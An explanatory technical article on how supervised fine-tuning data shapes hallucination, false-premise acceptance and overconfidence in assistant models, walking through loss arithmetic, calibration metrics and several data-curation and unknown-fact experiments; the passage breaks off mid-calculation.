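# How supervised fine-tuning data affects hallucination, false-premise acceptance and overconfidence in assistant models

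## Fine-tuning examples and the three failures

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with an example answer (the target), and train the model to reproduce those answers.

Before SFT, a model is pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. SFT trains it to answer instead. Most developers then use preference training, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer grades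 them, and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely. A fault in a finished assistant can come from any of these stages.

An SFT example can be very plain. Take the prompt "Who built the Eiffel Tower?" with the target "Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. The architect Stephen Sauvestre added the arches at its base." Training works through the target token by token. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the model's weights so as to reduce

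$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the target, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the target before it, and $T$ is the target's length. The sum shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write the target. No term in it depends on whether the target is true, or on whether the model had any way of knowing what the target states. Put an invented architect in Sauvestre's place and the procedure runs exactly as before. Researchers disagree about how much harm follows from that.

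The harm takes three forms. Hallucination is a false or unsupported claim stated as fact. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), gives the example of a model that names Jeddah instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia. False-premise acceptance means answering a question as if a false assumption in it were true, as when a model in another of the survey's examples is asked who first travelled to Mars and replies that Sarah Collins did, in 2022. Overconfidence means sounding surer than one's record warrants, as when a model claims to be 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets sixty of them right.

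The Sarah Collins answer shows all three failures, but they can also occur separately. A model asked which part of relativity won Einstein his Nobel Prize may accept the false premise and pick one, yet correctly name the photoelectric effect when asked directly what the prize was for. Teaching it more facts would not obviously help, because it already had the relevant fact and failed to use it. A model can also hallucinate without being overconfident. If it is wrong four times in ten and states 60% confidence every time, it makes many false claims, but its confidence matches its accuracy.

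An assistant that lacks an answer can also abstain, which means saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining for lack of knowledge. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is a different behaviour, because the model may know the answer. A model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate but would be useless, so a hallucination rate means little without the share of correct answers.

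### Three meanings of "hallucination"

Studies of fine-tuning use the word "hallucination" for at least three things, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

In its broadest use, "hallucination" means any false claim about the world. The answer "Jeddah" counts, whatever the reason for the mistake. To measure hallucination in this sense, a researcher needs only the model's answers and a trustworthy reference.

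A narrower use of "hallucination" covers only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so the researcher has to test the model both before and after. Suppose a base model gets 70 of 100 questions right. After fine-tuning it never abstains and gets 65 right, made up of 60 from the original 70 and 5 that it used to miss. This model has 35 hallucinations if every false claim counts, but 10 if only lost answers count. Its accuracy drops by only 5 points because the 5 new right answers offset half of the losses.

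The remaining use covers an invented account of something that does not exist, such as a crewed landing on Mars or a made-up court case. The model has no correct answer to retrieve, so the only good response is to say that the thing does not exist or to abstain.

HalluHard, a test from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, shows how much the choice matters. It checks separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim attached to it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which several newer Claude models have since overtaken. With web search on, its error rate on research questions was 7% for the existence of references and 29.5% for their content, so counting only invented references would have missed most of the errors.

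An "unsupported" statement can still be true. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly identifies Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. They class the addition as a hallucination because the reference text does not contain it, though they grant that it may be accurate. That rule is sensible for a summariser, which should stick to its source, but applied to an assistant answering from memory, it would class many true statements as hallucinations.

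### Measuring overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Measuring it requires knowing, for each answer, how confident the model was and whether the answer was correct, which is usually the easier of the two to determine. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three measures of confidence: the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens, the confidence it states ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. These measures can disagree within a single model. Users see only the text, so a model with well-calibrated token probabilities will still mislead them if it sounds equally sure of every answer.

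The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

There are $M$ groups and $N$ answers in all; $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the fraction of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Say a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 60 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are also right. The gap is 0.30 in the confident group and zero in the other. Each group holds half the answers, so

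$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.15.$$

A model can lower its ECE without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model in this example would have an ECE of zero if it assigned 60% confidence to all 200 answers. ECE also depends on how answers are grouped. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 60 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 90 right. The ECE is 0.30 if the two groups are kept separate, but zero if they are combined, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 75%. Finally, ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can get the same score. Showing that a model is overconfident also requires the sign of the gap.

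For these reasons, some researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The score in the original example is 0.285. Stating 60% for every answer would improve it only to 0.24. A model that stated 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one would score zero.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also report that instruction tuning (SFT on examples phrased as instructions) and reinforcement learning from human feedback worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

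### How common the failures still are

Leading models of autumn 2026 still hallucinate, though at very different rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual recall, penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not answer correctly. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon also had the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions), at 54. Carbon's two figures imply roughly 59 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 36 abstentions or partial answers per hundred questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, 68 per hundred, but its net score of 46 implies about 22 wrong answers, more than four times as many as Carbon. The available figures on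 false premises are a little older. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the developer's own test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty rate of 80.0%, against 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Figures on overconfidence are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration score in any. Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), does describe the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after a trial on biology research tasks, where it overrated small variations on existing work. All these results are for finished products, so they cannot show how much of the problem began with SFT.

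### What a curator can change

Someone who suspects the examples has a fairly short menu. Imagine that the base model knows about Gustave Eiffel's company and the 1889 fair but has no idea who Sauvestre was. The curator of the Eiffel Tower example could then:

- drop it, removing prompt and target together, along with whatever else the example taught about tone or format;
- delete claims from it, cutting the sentence about Sauvestre and leaving the rest;
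- rewrite it, for instance to correct an error, to add a hedge ("I'm not sure which architect worked on it"), or to put the answer in the base model's own words;
- relabel it as an abstention, keeping the prompt and making the target "I don't know";
- add new examples alongside it, such as a question with a false premise and a target that corrects the premise.

Relabelling would be a poor choice here because the model can name the tower's builder, and the new target would train it to say it can't. Relabelling would suit a prompt that asked only for the architect of the arches. Deleting would fail on that narrower prompt, because cutting the claim about Sauvestre would leave no answer.

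### Truth and belief

To choose among these operations, a curator has to know what is wrong with a target, which means checking whether its claims are true and whether the model believes them. Here, "believes" means only that the model reliably gives the claim as its answer when asked the relevant question before fine-tuning.

The two checks give four cases.

| Case | Claim in the target | What the base model answers when asked |
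|---|---|---|
| True and known | Riyadh is the capital of Saudi Arabia | Riyadh, every time |
| True but unknown | Stephen Sauvestre added the tower's arches | A different name on each attempt |
| False and recognised as false | Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia | Riyadh, every time |
| False but believed | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | That it is visible, having absorbed the myth |

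Filtering a dataset for factual accuracy and filtering it by the base model's knowledge give different results for claims that are true but unknown and claims that are false but believed. An accuracy filter would keep the Sauvestre example, which is true but unknown, and remove the Great Wall example, which is false but believed. A filter that tested only the base model's knowledge would do the reverse. Both would keep Riyadh and remove Jeddah, so an experiment that uses only those two kinds of example cannot show which filter is better.

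Examples in real datasets don't always fit the table's categories. A wrong birth year for an obscure painter is false, but for the model it is much like a true but unknown claim, because in both cases the target supplies a detail that the model could not have produced or checked. A model might also name Sauvestre in three attempts out of ten, so a researcher has to decide how often it must give the right answer for the fact to count as "known".

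Which case applies also depends on both the individual claim and the model. The Eiffel Tower target contains one sentence that is true and known and another that is true but unknown, so a single label for the whole example would be wrong for one of them. A larger base model might have learned both facts, in which case the same examples would contain fewer unknown facts for it than for the smaller model.

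## The view that models copy the errors in their examples

The simplest explanation of the three failures is that the model learned them from the target responses in its fine-tuning data. SFT makes a model more likely to reproduce its targets, so a target that gives Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia makes the model more likely to answer "Jeddah". On this view, the remedy is to find the wrong targets and delete or correct them, which is the reasoning behind ordinary quality filtering.

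In its strongest form, the view holds that models copy habits as well as false claims. A target response that explains which part of relativity won Einstein his Nobel Prize shows the model how to go along with a false premise, and one that states a guess without hedging shows it how to be overconfident. On this view, hallucination, false-premise acceptance and overconfidence need no special mechanism, because the model is imitating examples of all three in its fine-tuning data.

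### What the loss rewards

The loss defined earlier is for a single example. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, write the SFT objective as the average of that sum over the whole dataset, and the average is what matters when targets disagree. Suppose a dataset asks for the capital of Saudi Arabia 1,000 times in varied wordings, and 900 targets say Riyadh while 100 say Jeddah. If the model gives Jeddah probability $p$ and Riyadh the rest, its average loss on these questions is

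$$L(p) = -0.9\log(1-p) - 0.1\log p.$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $0.9/(1-p) = 0.1/p$, so the loss is lowest at $p = 0.1$, where it is 0.325 using natural logarithms. A model that gave Jeddah only 1% would be more accurate but would have a higher loss, 0.470, because it would be penalised heavily on the hundred Jeddah targets. In general, if a fraction $q$ of the targets contain one particular wrong answer, the loss-minimising model gives that answer probability $q$.

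How often users see the error depends on how the system picks an answer from the model's probabilities. If it samples, it answers "Jeddah" one time in ten. If it always picks the most likely answer, it answers "Riyadh" every time, and the hundred bad targets have no visible effect. With sampling, longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If each answer makes ten independent claims, each wrong 10% of the time, only about 35% of answers are free of error.

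A system that always picks the most likely answer stays right until some wrong answer becomes more common than the right one. If every bad target says Jeddah, that happens when bad targets pass 50%. If the bad targets are spread evenly over six cities, Riyadh still wins with 40% of the targets against 10% for each rival. Scattered errors can therefore be harmless even when they are the majority. Systematic errors can do harm at a much lower rate. If one annotator wrote all the questions about Gulf states and always named the largest port as the capital, those targets might be only 2% of the dataset, but they would be all of its evidence on that kind of question. The model would learn the wrong rule, whatever method the developer uses to generate text.

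This argument applies to a model trained to the lowest possible loss on plentiful data. Real SFT usually makes only a few passes over the data, and the base model may already give Riyadh a high probability. Large models can also memorise individual bad targets, though Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned consistent patterns before they fitted noise. Many facts also appear only once in an SFT dataset. If the only target about an obscure painter is wrong, there are no correct targets to offset it, so only what the base model learned in pretraining can counteract the error.

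### Removing and correcting bad targets

*Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chen and Mueller, 2024) was an early test of automatic filtering. Chen and Mueller corrupted 20% of the training targets in three datasets, by swapping answers between emails or replacing the answer with a random sentence from the article. Their method, CLEAR, used the model they were about to fine-tune to estimate confidence in each target. The estimate combined the model's own rating with a check on whether several freshly generated answers agreed with the target. CLEAR dropped the half of the examples with the lowest confidence and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The fine-tuned model then wrote replacement answers, and CLEAR restored a dropped example with its new answer if the model rated that answer better with high confidence.

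The results for GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, were as follows.

| Training data | SQuAD-N: find the answer in an article | Email-N: classify an email | DROP-N: read and calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, errors included | 64.5% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| A random half | 62.9% | 43.0% | 65.2% |
| The more trusted half | 81.5% | 46.7% | 71.7% |
| Filtered, then corrected | 81.9% | 56.3% | 73.0% |

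The random half serves as a control. On DROP-N, it accounts for more than half of the gain from filtering, so training on less data helped for some reason. On SQuAD-N, it produced no gain, so the 17-point rise from filtering is hard to attribute to anything but the choice of examples. The idealised argument doesn't explain that rise. Chen and Mueller generated answers at temperature 0, which means taking the most likely token at every step, so scattered errors in 20% of the examples should have done no harm. Either errors do more harm in real fine-tuning than the formula predicts, or the filter also removed faults in the original data.

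CLEAR does not show that filtering reduces hallucination. It measured the share of answers that exactly matched a reference, and on two of the tasks the answer had to come from an article in the prompt. The filter also relied on the model's confidence in each target, so it partly favored targets consistent with what the model had already learned.

*Listen to the Context* (Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues, 2025) examined faults that were already in the data. It studied ClimateGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers climate questions using retrieved passages, and measured the share of the model's claims that those passages support. The original model scored 30% with the passages and 25% without seeing them, so it was making almost no use of them.

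The likely cause was in the training data. For many examples, annotators had supplied only web addresses as sources, and a heuristic had then picked part of each page as the passage. In the largest such group, the passages supported 43% of the claims in the target responses. The other claims may have been true, but the examples taught the model to make claims that its passage didn't support. When the researchers left out about 3,300 examples with attached passages, roughly 4% of the training set, the supported share of the model's claims rose to 57%. It fell back to 49% when they also left out examples of summarising or extracting from a given text, where support was 90%, so those examples had evidently been helping.

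The model had copied a habit, as the strong form of the view predicts. But it did not become better informed. On questions answered without retrieval, the share of claims supported by a climate library went from 59% to 57%. Thulke and colleagues also removed whole groups of examples, including about a thousand whose targets were 91% supported, and did not compare the result with that of removing a random 4% of the examples.

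A later study from much the same team comes closer to testing the copying view by removing false claims from the targets and counting false claims in the output. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model on about 3,500 prompts. For prompts that called for facts, they trained one version on the base model's own answers, unchecked. For another, they checked such answers against Wikipedia, removed the unsupported claims and had GPT-4o-mini write new targets from what was left. On questions about 500 assorted real-world subjects, the share of the model's claims that were supported rose from 73.0% with unchecked targets to 80.1% with checked ones. The number of supported claims barely changed, which implies that unsupported claims fell from about 2,900 to 1,900. On biographies, the supported share rose from 34.0% to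 42.3%, but the model also made 28% fewer supported claims.

The comparison changed more than the number of false claims. A second model had reworded the checked targets, and for the checked version the base model was also prompted for longer answers before the fact-check. Without that prompting, the biography figure reached only 37.8%. A cleaner experiment would delete only the false claims from real targets, leave the other wording unchanged, and delete the same number of true claims from a comparison set. None of these three studies did that, so the evidence that removing false claims reduces hallucination is suggestive at best.

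### Training on wrong reasoning

Mathematics allows a harsher test, because researchers can make every target wrong and check the results automatically. The targets in these experiments are reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem in writing before giving a final answer. If models simply copied errors, training on traces that end in wrong answers should severely reduce their accuracy.

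Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found that the model they trained did not copy the errors in its examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, already a working assistant, on about 4,600 long traces from a reasoning model, and damaged the traces in various ways. The accuracy figures below are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
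|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Correct, with 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| Correct, with 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct, with all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Correct, with all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct, with all steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Traces with wrong answers gave about two-thirds of the benefit of traces with correct answers. The remaining gap is uncertain because most of it comes from the 30-problem AIME 2024 competition, where the scores of 40% and 30% differ by only three problems.

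The cross-entropy argument accounts rather well for the collapse when every digit is random, even though the collapse seems to refute the idea that content is unimportant. When 70% of digits are randomised, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time, since a random replacement is sometimes right, while each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time. The correct digit is still the best guess by a wide margin. When all digits are randomised, every digit has a 10% chance, so the targets carry no information about arithmetic and train the model to write noise.

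Shuffling the steps introduced a systematic fault into the examples, and the model copied it. Over 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The model's accuracy fell even though every shuffled example still ended in an intact written solution.

Chandra and colleagues tested smaller base models and found that the effect of training on wrong-answer traces depended on the task. They collected right-answer and wrong-answer traces from one 27-billion-parameter model, which keeps the style of the two sets similar. On grade-school problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 40% after training on wrong-answer traces and 38% after training on right-answer ones. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 19% with wrong-answer traces and 23% with right-answer ones. The gap was larger on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an exact target number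 from a few given numbers, where the same model scored 16% with wrong-answer traces and 36% with right-answer ones. On the two mathematics tests, both kinds of trace led to higher scores than solutions written by people, but the traces differed from those solutions in wording as well as correctness. Training on the larger model's paraphrases of the human solutions, instead of the originals, raised Gemma-2-2B's MATH score from 17% to 20%.

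*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) also provides a clear case of models copying bad computation. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter base model on solutions to grade-school problems, into which they had inserted realistic mistakes, such as multiplying where the problem calls for division. In many versions, they carried the mistake through every later step to the final answer. SFT on clean traces gave 43.61% accuracy, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. When every example was corrupted, accuracy averaged 13.80% across versions and was close to zero in the worst one. It fell most when sound reasoning led up to a substituted wrong answer, and least when faulty reasoning ended in the right answer. Copying would produce this pattern, because the test marks only the final answer.

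A small base model has less existing skill than a 32-billion-parameter assistant, which probably explains part of the contrast with Li and colleagues' results. The kind of error also matters. Chandra and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but are harmed by even a few errors that corrupt everything after them.

The damage was also reversible. Misra and colleagues followed SFT with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and accuracy returned to about 60% regardless of how much of the SFT data they had corrupted. A model fine-tuned on eight three-line examples of nonsense addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached a final accuracy of 69.30%, compared with 60.71% for one fine-tuned on the full set of correct solutions. The model seems to have learned the layout from SFT and the arithmetic from reinforcement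 learning. However, the recovery depended on a scorer that had the right answers, and most open-ended factual questions have no such scorer.

### Why accuracy can survive

A trace with a wrong answer is mostly right, and because the loss adds up over every token, a forty-step solution with one slip trains the model on thirty-nine sound steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces and ten right-answer traces from their 27-billion-parameter model. They judged that six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems and that four of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. One of those four reached the correct total of 9 in a counting problem by counting some combinations twice and missing others. When they had the model write thoroughly bad traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and trained only on those, accuracy on MATH fell to 8%, compared with 23% after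 training on right-answer traces.

Sorting traces by final answer is a crude way to remove errors, and it can discard useful material. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 unfiltered traces with training on the 421 that ended correctly. The unfiltered set led to a score of 50.0% on the AIME 2025 competition, against 43.3% for the filtered set. But the unfiltered set was also more than twice as large and included more of the long attempts at hard problems, so the result does not show that wrong answers help a model. *EntroCoT* (2026) instead targeted traces with a right answer but wrong steps, and reports an average accuracy gain of 2.71% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that checking the steps is more useful than checking the answer.

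The model's existing ability also matters. Li and colleagues' model could already solve over half of the test problems, and the traces taught it to work for longer. After training on correct traces, its average response to an AIME problem grew from 825 tokens to 15,902. A model can learn to keep going and check its work even from an example that reaches a wrong answer.

None of this carries over easily to facts. A model has little opportunity to repeat the wrong answer to one algebra problem, because the next problem usually has a different answer, whereas it can repeat the mistake that Jeddah is the Saudi capital every time someone asks. A factual training target may also be a single short claim, with no correct steps for the model to learn from.

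A mathematics score also doesn't measure honesty or confidence. Li, Chandra and Misra and their colleagues all scored final answers, so a confident wrong answer counted the same as an admission that the model was stuck. Suppose two models each solve 63 problems in a hundred. One says it is unsure about most of the other 37, and the other presents all 37 wrong answers as proven. Both get the same score, and they still would if training on wrong mathematics had also changed how one of them behaved on unrelated prompts.

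## The view that unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess

A rival view holds that even correct fine-tuning answers can teach a model to hallucinate, if they contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. The copying view, by contrast, implies that a dataset without errors would be safe. For example, a base model that never learned Stephen Sauvestre's name can't retrieve it when fine-tuned to write that he added the Eiffel Tower's arches. On this view, the model learns to give a name anyway, and will keep doing so when users ask about other buildings.

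### The argument from behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning means training a system to imitate demonstrations, and SFT is one form of it. The best-known version of the argument comes from Schulman's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a talk by a co-founder of OpenAI. The Decoder reported the talk, and Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) restated its argument at more length. The argument is roughly as follows.

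1. During pretraining, a model stores facts about the world. Schulman pictures the store as a knowledge graph, a web in which, say, a film is joined to its genre.
2. Fine-tuning mostly teaches the model how to use this store and adds little to it.
3. The people who write targets can't see what is in the store, so some of their targets state facts that are missing from it.
4. Training makes those targets more likely all the same.
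5. The model can't get there by looking the fact up. So whatever it learns that carries over to other questions is a habit of giving specific answers without having the knowledge behind them.

Schulman uses examples from *Star Wars*. If a base model has already learned that the film is science fiction, fine-tuning it on that answer trains it to use what it has learned. But if it has never encountered the title of the Han Solo spin-off, fine-tuning it on the answer "Solo" trains it to answer even when it hasn't learned the fact. Both answers are true, and the person who wrote them would see no difference between them.

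The argument depends mainly on step 5. Goldberg points out that a model might just memorise the question about Han Solo and its answer, which would be harmless but not very useful, since users will ask about other things. Developers want the model to generalise from its examples, and he argues that an example the model couldn't have answered teaches it to make things up.

Conversely, a target that says "I don't know" about something the model does know teaches it to withhold an answer. Goldberg expects both guessing and withholding when developers fine-tune one model on another's outputs, because the two models will have learned different facts.

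Two years before the talk, Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made a similar argument in terms of probability. Let $x$ be what the demonstrator writes and $h$ the background facts that the demonstrator knew and the model does not. A perfect imitator writes $x$ with probability

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h),$$

which is the same as picking an $h$ at random, in proportion to how likely the model finds it, and then writing as if it had observed $h$. Say the model gives Sauvestre a 40% chance and spreads the rest over other architects. It will name one of them in the same flat tone that the annotator used, even if its token probabilities are well calibrated.

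A model trained to imitate annotators also copies how often they admit ignorance. If annotators know the answers to 95 questions in a hundred and admit they don't know the other five, a model that knows only 60 will still abstain on about five and guess on about 35. A model that knows more than its annotators would sound less sure than it should.

Goldberg's readers raised two objections. One was that a figure in the paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that Schulman helped to build, shows SFT models hallucinating less than base models. But SFT could reduce hallucination overall even if some of its examples increase it, and the argument is only about those examples. The other objection, which needed an experiment to answer, was that training all of a model's weights may add the missing fact to the model's knowledge, as pretraining does, in which case step 2 fails.

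### Grading facts by how well the model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment on the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short questions, such as where someone was born or which country a place is in, built from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question many times. They put four solved examples of the same kind before each question so that the base model would answer it. They drew ten such sets of examples at random, and for each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness, which makes 170 answers per question. From these answers, their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), sorts facts into four grades.

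| Grade | How the model answered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten most-likely answers right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some of the ten right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None of the ten right, but at least one of the 160 sampled answers | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None of the 170 right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

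Just over a third of the facts were classified as Unknown. The model's wrong answers were still of the right type. When asked about Benedict, for example, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, which are all US states.

The grades are approximate because Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. When they read 100 rejected answers, ten were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail. Still, the model seems not to know the facts graded Unknown, since none of the models they later fine-tuned on other facts got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

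### What happens as the model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned versions of the model on different sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of Unknown facts while keeping the mix of question types fixed. The test questions had no people, places or other entities in common with the training sets, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. No version would be able to answer a question whose answer the model had never known. They therefore treated a difference in accuracy between two versions as a difference in hallucination, in the narrow sense of wrong answers to questions that the base model could answer.

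A larger share of Unknown facts lowered accuracy however long the training lasted. But a set with more Unknown facts also has fewer known ones, and that alone might explain the drop. So the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set and retrained on the rest. The result depended on how long they trained.

Early stopping keeps the version of the model that scores best on held-out questions, which here came after five to ten passes over the data. At that point, deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference, so they had neither helped nor hurt. After 50 passes, when the model could recite every training answer, the Unknown examples had clearly hurt performance, and more so where they made up a larger share of the data. The extra passes barely hurt models trained without Unknown facts, so long training alone did not cause the damage.

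The reason for the delay is that the model learned Unknown facts much more slowly. When early stopping ended the training, it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the accuracy of all their models after every pass:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

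Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$ terms count the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The line accounts for 86% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.86$). For a training set that is half known and half Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all of the known half and none of the Unknown half, and 36.4% once it has learned both. For such a set, the researchers measured 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes. Both predictions are more than two points too low, but the predicted fall is almost exactly right.

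Gekhman and colleagues updated all the weights, and the model eventually learned the new facts, but it got worse at other questions while learning them. This addresses the objection that full fine-tuning would just add the fact.

Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven kinds of question that the training set didn't contain, including who founded an organisation and who wrote a book, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds it did contain. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without grounds in general. This result fits Schulman's argument best.

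### Which facts are worth training on

If training on unknown facts is harmful, the best training set might contain only facts the model knows perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by training on one grade of knowledge at a time.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
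|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

MaybeKnown facts were the most useful because training on them helped with other MaybeKnown facts. With early stopping, a model trained on them got 69.9% of the MaybeKnown test questions right, against 60.1% for one trained on HighlyKnown facts. These examples plausibly teach the model to commit to an answer it half knows. This is in a sense guessing, but it helps because the model has partial knowledge to guess from. The advice to "train only on what the model knows" is therefore too simple, at least if "knows" means "gets right every time".

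The sharpest drop is in the row for Unknown facts. After a few passes over facts it had no knowledge of, the model still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly, but after 50 passes it missed nearly half of them. Overall accuracy understates this loss because the model gained a few correct answers to WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions.

The practical advice is to stop training early or filter out the Unknown examples. Early stopping takes less work, but Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well on a mixture of tasks with different best stopping points. Ordinary assistant training uses such a mixture. The worst figures also come from 50 passes over the training data, far more than is usual in SFT. The study used one model and answers of a few words, and it leaves open how to grade the many claims in a long target.

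### Wrong answers that follow the training targets

Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured what happens to questions the model could answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines what determines a model's response when it doesn't know the answer.

Their hypothesis starts from the loss. On a familiar training question the model can lower its loss by using the question to find the answer. On an unfamiliar one the question is little help, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what sort of target such questions tend to have. The best it can do without using the question is a single "blind guess" for all of them:

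$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, which in SFT is the target. For the SFT loss, the answer is just the mix of targets across the unfamiliar examples. It is the same arithmetic by which 10% of Jeddah targets yield "Jeddah" 10% of the time, except that the model now pools many different questions because it can't tell them apart in any useful way. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this blind guess whenever a user asked it something unfamiliar.

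They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how little probability the base model gave to the right answer. They fine-tuned one model on targets spread evenly over the letters A to D. For a second model, the targets on familiar questions were still even, but those on unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards an even split between B and C.

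A second experiment used trivia questions with free-text answers. Kang and colleagues called a question unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than half of 12 attempts. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers changed the targets for unfamiliar questions to "I don't know", the model gave that response more often instead. To check whether the number of "I don't know" targets explained this, they trained another model on just as many without tying them to the unfamiliar questions. Its behaviour did not vary with familiarity, so the effect depended on pairing those targets with unfamiliar questions.

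The same logic held when they replaced targets with a score. In reinforcement learning on MMLU, a right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. A blind guess among four letters is then worth

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

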